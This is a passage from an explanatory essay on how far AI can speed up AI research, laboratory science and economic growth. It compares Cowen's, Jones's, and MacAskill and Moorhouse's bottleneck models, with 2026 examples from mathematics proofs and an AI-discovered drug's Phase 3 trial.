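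The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. In a note for METR, where both work, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

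A shortage of experiments would reduce the gain per point in this calculation, because more capable AI researchers would spend more of their time waiting for chips. AI researchers also run on chips, so if a developer's stock were fixed, each chip used to run them would be unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

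Time can also hold back research, even when chips are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model predicts automated research will keep accelerating if algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew in the past. But a million researchers can't necessarily do in a day what a thousand do in three years, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

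### A direct test

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people working with the same limited public data. Whitfill, for example, co-authored the estimate of σ, the estimate of r and the 15% threshold. Better data would have to come from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to its research teams and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill had already proposed random compute budgets. Random assignment would remove a weakness of the spending data, which is that companies choose their mix of inputs for reasons outsiders can't see.

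Such a trial would be expensive if it used people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using cheaper AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The survey would be easy to run but could reveal little about a ceiling, because the rival values of ρ predict almost the same result when an input only doubles. A trial with AI researchers could raise cognitive labour a hundredfold, and the values then predict clearly different speeds. The company would also have to test the teams' best ideas in a very large training run, to see whether what worked in small experiments still works at the frontier.

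## How far can AI speed up laboratory science and the growth that follows from it?

Better algorithms let an AI developer run more experiments on the same chips. Laboratory science has no close equivalent, because cells do not grow faster and patients do not recover sooner when software improves. Tyler Cowen thinks limits like these, together with slow institutions, will keep AI's effect on economic growth small in any given year.

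### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen made his case in a January 2025 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Tyler Cowen*, and in a February 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He argued that if an economy has five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful, the other four limit output more than before. An extra unit of any of those four then becomes more valuable, and an extra unit of intelligence less valuable.

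AI might raise the rate of good ideas for drugs tenfold. Cowen writes that progress would depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs, not on how fast researchers discovered them, until the agency changed its procedures. He told Patel that a drug that used to take 20 years might take 10, but would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation at the end.

Cowen's other main argument is cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. Suppose people spend half their money on products whose output grows by 20% a year and half on products whose output grows by 2%. The economy grows by 11% at first. But the fast-growing products become cheaper, and if people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, those products' share of spending falls. When that share falls to a tenth, the economy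 grows by only 3.8%.

Cowen counts government, health care, education and non-profit organisations as slow sectors, and estimates that together they make up roughly half of the US economy. He thinks it could take 30 years for competitors to replace organisations that fail to use AI. Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, while AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is only one case of a more general problem, in which having plenty of one input makes the others scarcer.

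Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth, and calls this "very much a guess". The size of the slow sectors alone can't explain such a low estimate. Even if half of the economy did not change at all, the other half would need to speed up by only one point a year to add half a point overall, so Cowen must expect slow adoption there too. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a later podcast interview, he compares AI to the information technology of the late 1990s, which he credits with raising US productivity growth by about half a point. He accepts that AI is far better than the software of that time but thinks people's ability to use it sets the limit.

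If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, incomes after 40 years would be about 22% higher than without it. That seems small, given that Cowen expects people to look back on two completely different worlds. His explanation is that growth statistics miss much of the change, because nobody knows how to express a cure for a previously incurable disease as a growth rate.

He expects the largest gains to come from better science, which he thinks "could take ten years or more in many areas". Progress would be almost unlimited in sciences that need no experiments, but he doubts that simulations can replace experiments in most sciences within 20 or 30 years. He predicts more new biological ideas than anyone will know what to do with, and millions of jobs running experiments to test them. He still expects medicine to cure nearly everything that kills people within about 40 years.

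Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. He says Cowen wrongly treats intelligence as an ordinary input whose value falls as it becomes common. In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz discusses Patel's idea of a company staffed entirely by AI. It could copy its best workers, or whole teams, whenever it needed them, and each copy would know everything the original had learned. Shortages of talent, training and management would ease along with the shortage of intelligence.

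This reply works well for limits inside a company, where AI can replace the people who cause the delay, but less well for legal or physical limits, since a company of AI workers would still have to test its drugs on patients. Cowen also points out that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the necessary knowledge is not scarce. The two sides disagree about how many of the remaining limits AI can remove, and Benjamin Jones's model offers a way to quantify this for research.

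### How the remaining tasks limit research

Jones divides research into many tasks, some done by people and others by machines, including both AI and laboratory equipment. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how well it performs them, and ρ. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible.

In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated ρ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and concluded that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. At that value, the pace of research is a harmonic mean of the pace of its tasks. If two equally important tasks both run at a speed of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the mean rises only to 2. A ρ of −1 therefore limits research much more tightly than Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0 for AI research. However, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the effect of varying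 the people who do the research, and better machines may have a different effect.

Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Jones first supposes that machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, while people do the rest as before. At ρ = −1, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast, which is 1.5 × 1.5. One factor of 1.5 comes from no longer waiting for the machines, and the other comes from spending the laboratory's whole budget on the human tasks instead of two thirds of it.

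Smarter AI does not by itself improve microscopes, particle accelerators or buildings. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half stay as they are, progress becomes at most 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The limit is 4 if it takes over 25% of them and 225 if it takes over 90%. At ρ = −1, the limit equals 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending on tasks AI does not do. When people keep a tenth of their tasks, that share falls from two thirds to one fifteenth, and 15 squared is 225.

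The table extends these cases. Jones gives four of the figures (2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225), and the others follow from his formulas.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Limit if AI does all present machine tasks (today's pace = 1) | Limit if AI does half of them (today's pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

The right-hand column better describes a laboratory that depends on equipment. In that column, research becomes at most 36 times as fast, even if AI takes over every human task. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. To reach this threshold, AI must take over about half of the human tasks if it does all the machine tasks, and more than three quarters if it does only half the machine tasks.

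Even these limits may be too high for clinical trials. The limits assume that money saved on automated tasks can speed up the others, but extra money does little to shorten a trial. Without this shift of money, the limit of 225 would be only 15.

The figures also cover only the initial speedup. Earlier progress in economic growth and computer chips has made further progress harder, so Jones expects smaller long-run gains in both.

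### From faster research to faster growth

Jones's "double bottleneck" arises when the results of different fields are combined, because the slowest fields hold back the whole economy. He sees a similar problem in health. A person depends on many organs, so a cure for cancer would extend life much less if heart disease and dementia remained. To make productivity grow ten times as fast, AI would have to remove bottlenecks in a large share of research fields.

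A study of US companies by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues suggests that growth can already lag behind the supply of new ideas. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes the study, which used more than four decades of data on research spending, patents and company growth. Companies were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and those ideas still helped them grow, but trends common to all companies were pulling growth down. The study does not identify these trends. EIG suggests they could include a slower spread of ideas between companies, slower workforce growth and political influence by large firms.

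If Fort and colleagues are right, ideas from AI would still add to growth, but they would not remove whatever is holding it back. But patents are a rough measure of ideas, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about research, finding that it takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep computer chips improving at their historical pace.

None of this rules out a large effect in the long run. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today. He calls this "economically meaningful" AI. The increase of 0.8 percentage points is not much more than Cowen's guess.

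### What earlier research tools did

Jones also draws on the history of research tools to argue that ρ is low. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, but other bottlenecks remained. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made one important part of drug design vastly more productive without greatly accelerating the whole process. Erdil and Barnett made a similar argument about programming tools in their article for Epoch AI.

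Charles Jones, another economist, applies the argument to the whole economy. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts, an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its rate since 1870. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In the CES function with equal weights, that ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −4, a much tighter limit than a ρ of −1, at which output could double.

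The historical argument is incomplete because nobody knows how fast science or the economy would have advanced without computers. Conversable Economist suggests that the US may have needed all of its inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If discoveries were becoming harder to make, better tools may have prevented a slowdown.

Earlier tools did a few tasks extremely well and left the rest to people. A computer could invert a matrix, but an economist still had to choose the question, find the data and interpret the result. In Benjamin Jones's model, with ρ fixed at −1, the possible speed-up is 2.25 times if machines do only their present tasks and 225 times if AI takes over most of the human ones. The slow response to computers is therefore good evidence that excelling at a few tasks achieves little, but poor evidence about the effect of an AI system that does nearly all of them.

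New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the others. To take over most tasks in a laboratory, AI would have to handle samples and equipment as well as reason about them. Until robots can do the physical work, the comparison between AI and earlier tools remains fairly good.

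### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought are much more optimistic about the pace of technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. They start from the growth of research effort, estimating that AI's contribution grows at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

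Using a standard growth model, they calculate that total research effort would have to increase about 600-fold over the decade. This accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and for each researcher getting less done when more of them work at once. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches humanity's, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress if thinking were the only input.

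MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs physical work and equipment as well as thought, and that some experiments have to run one after another. But they expect these limits to leave room for a century of progress, partly because some fields could advance enormously even if medicine and particle physics stood still. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing and designing the best experiments, reuse existing data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Scarce experiments would become more valuable, so companies would invest in more of them, first by moving people into laboratories and later by using robots. Finally, developers could train AI specifically for research, whereas human brains evolved for other purposes.

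To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase in research effort by another factor of ten, to about 10,000-fold. This extra factor is an assumption, and it helps only if more thinking can make up for the missing experiments. A century of progress in a decade means ten times the usual pace, the same threshold that Jones uses. In the CES function with equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, if ρ is below about −0.3, neither a 10,000-fold nor a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would reach that pace.

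MacAskill and Moorhouse's case therefore depends on running more experiments or learning far more from each one. Jones assumes that laboratories have a fixed budget and face fixed prices, while they expect automated factories to build robots and equipment in rapidly growing numbers. If that happened early in the decade, Jones's limits would no longer apply to the laboratories they describe. If it took most of the decade, researchers would have more ideas than their laboratories could test for much of that time.

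MacAskill and Moorhouse also combine fields differently from Jones. They average progress across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics and computer science can make up for a lack of progress in medicine. Jones gives most weight to the slowest areas because he is asking about productivity and health. Both could be right, because technology as a whole might advance by a century while living standards rose much less. But a century of progress measured this way might look unlike the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of advances since 1925 includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which required a great deal of physical testing.

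They agree with Jones that mathematics and computing are among the fields that should speed up most, and that drug development and particle physics are among those that should speed up least.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shape of four-dimensional spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, can verify the main result in both cases, so neither discovering nor confirming it requires a laboratory. Cowen expected AI to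 solve many famous mathematical problems, but he doubts that the solutions will raise living standards much until people turn them into products, which involves testing and regulation.

Drug development still takes years. Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, on 9 September 2026, according to its announcement *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026). Phase 3 is normally the last large test before a company applies for approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would mean late 2029 at the earliest. Better AI could not have shortened that wait much. It might still help choose drugs that are more likely to work, so that each trial produces more progress even if it takes just as long. A single drug in an unfinished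 trial can't show whether this is happening.

A September 2026 survey, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, covers science more broadly. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

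In its early stages, an experiment bottleneck would look like a growing backlog of untested ideas, but a longer backlog doesn't mean that scientists are making fewer discoveries. They may be testing more ideas than before and still falling behind because AI helps them think of even more. A laboratory could also discover more with the same number of experiments if AI becomes good at picking the hypotheses most likely to be right.
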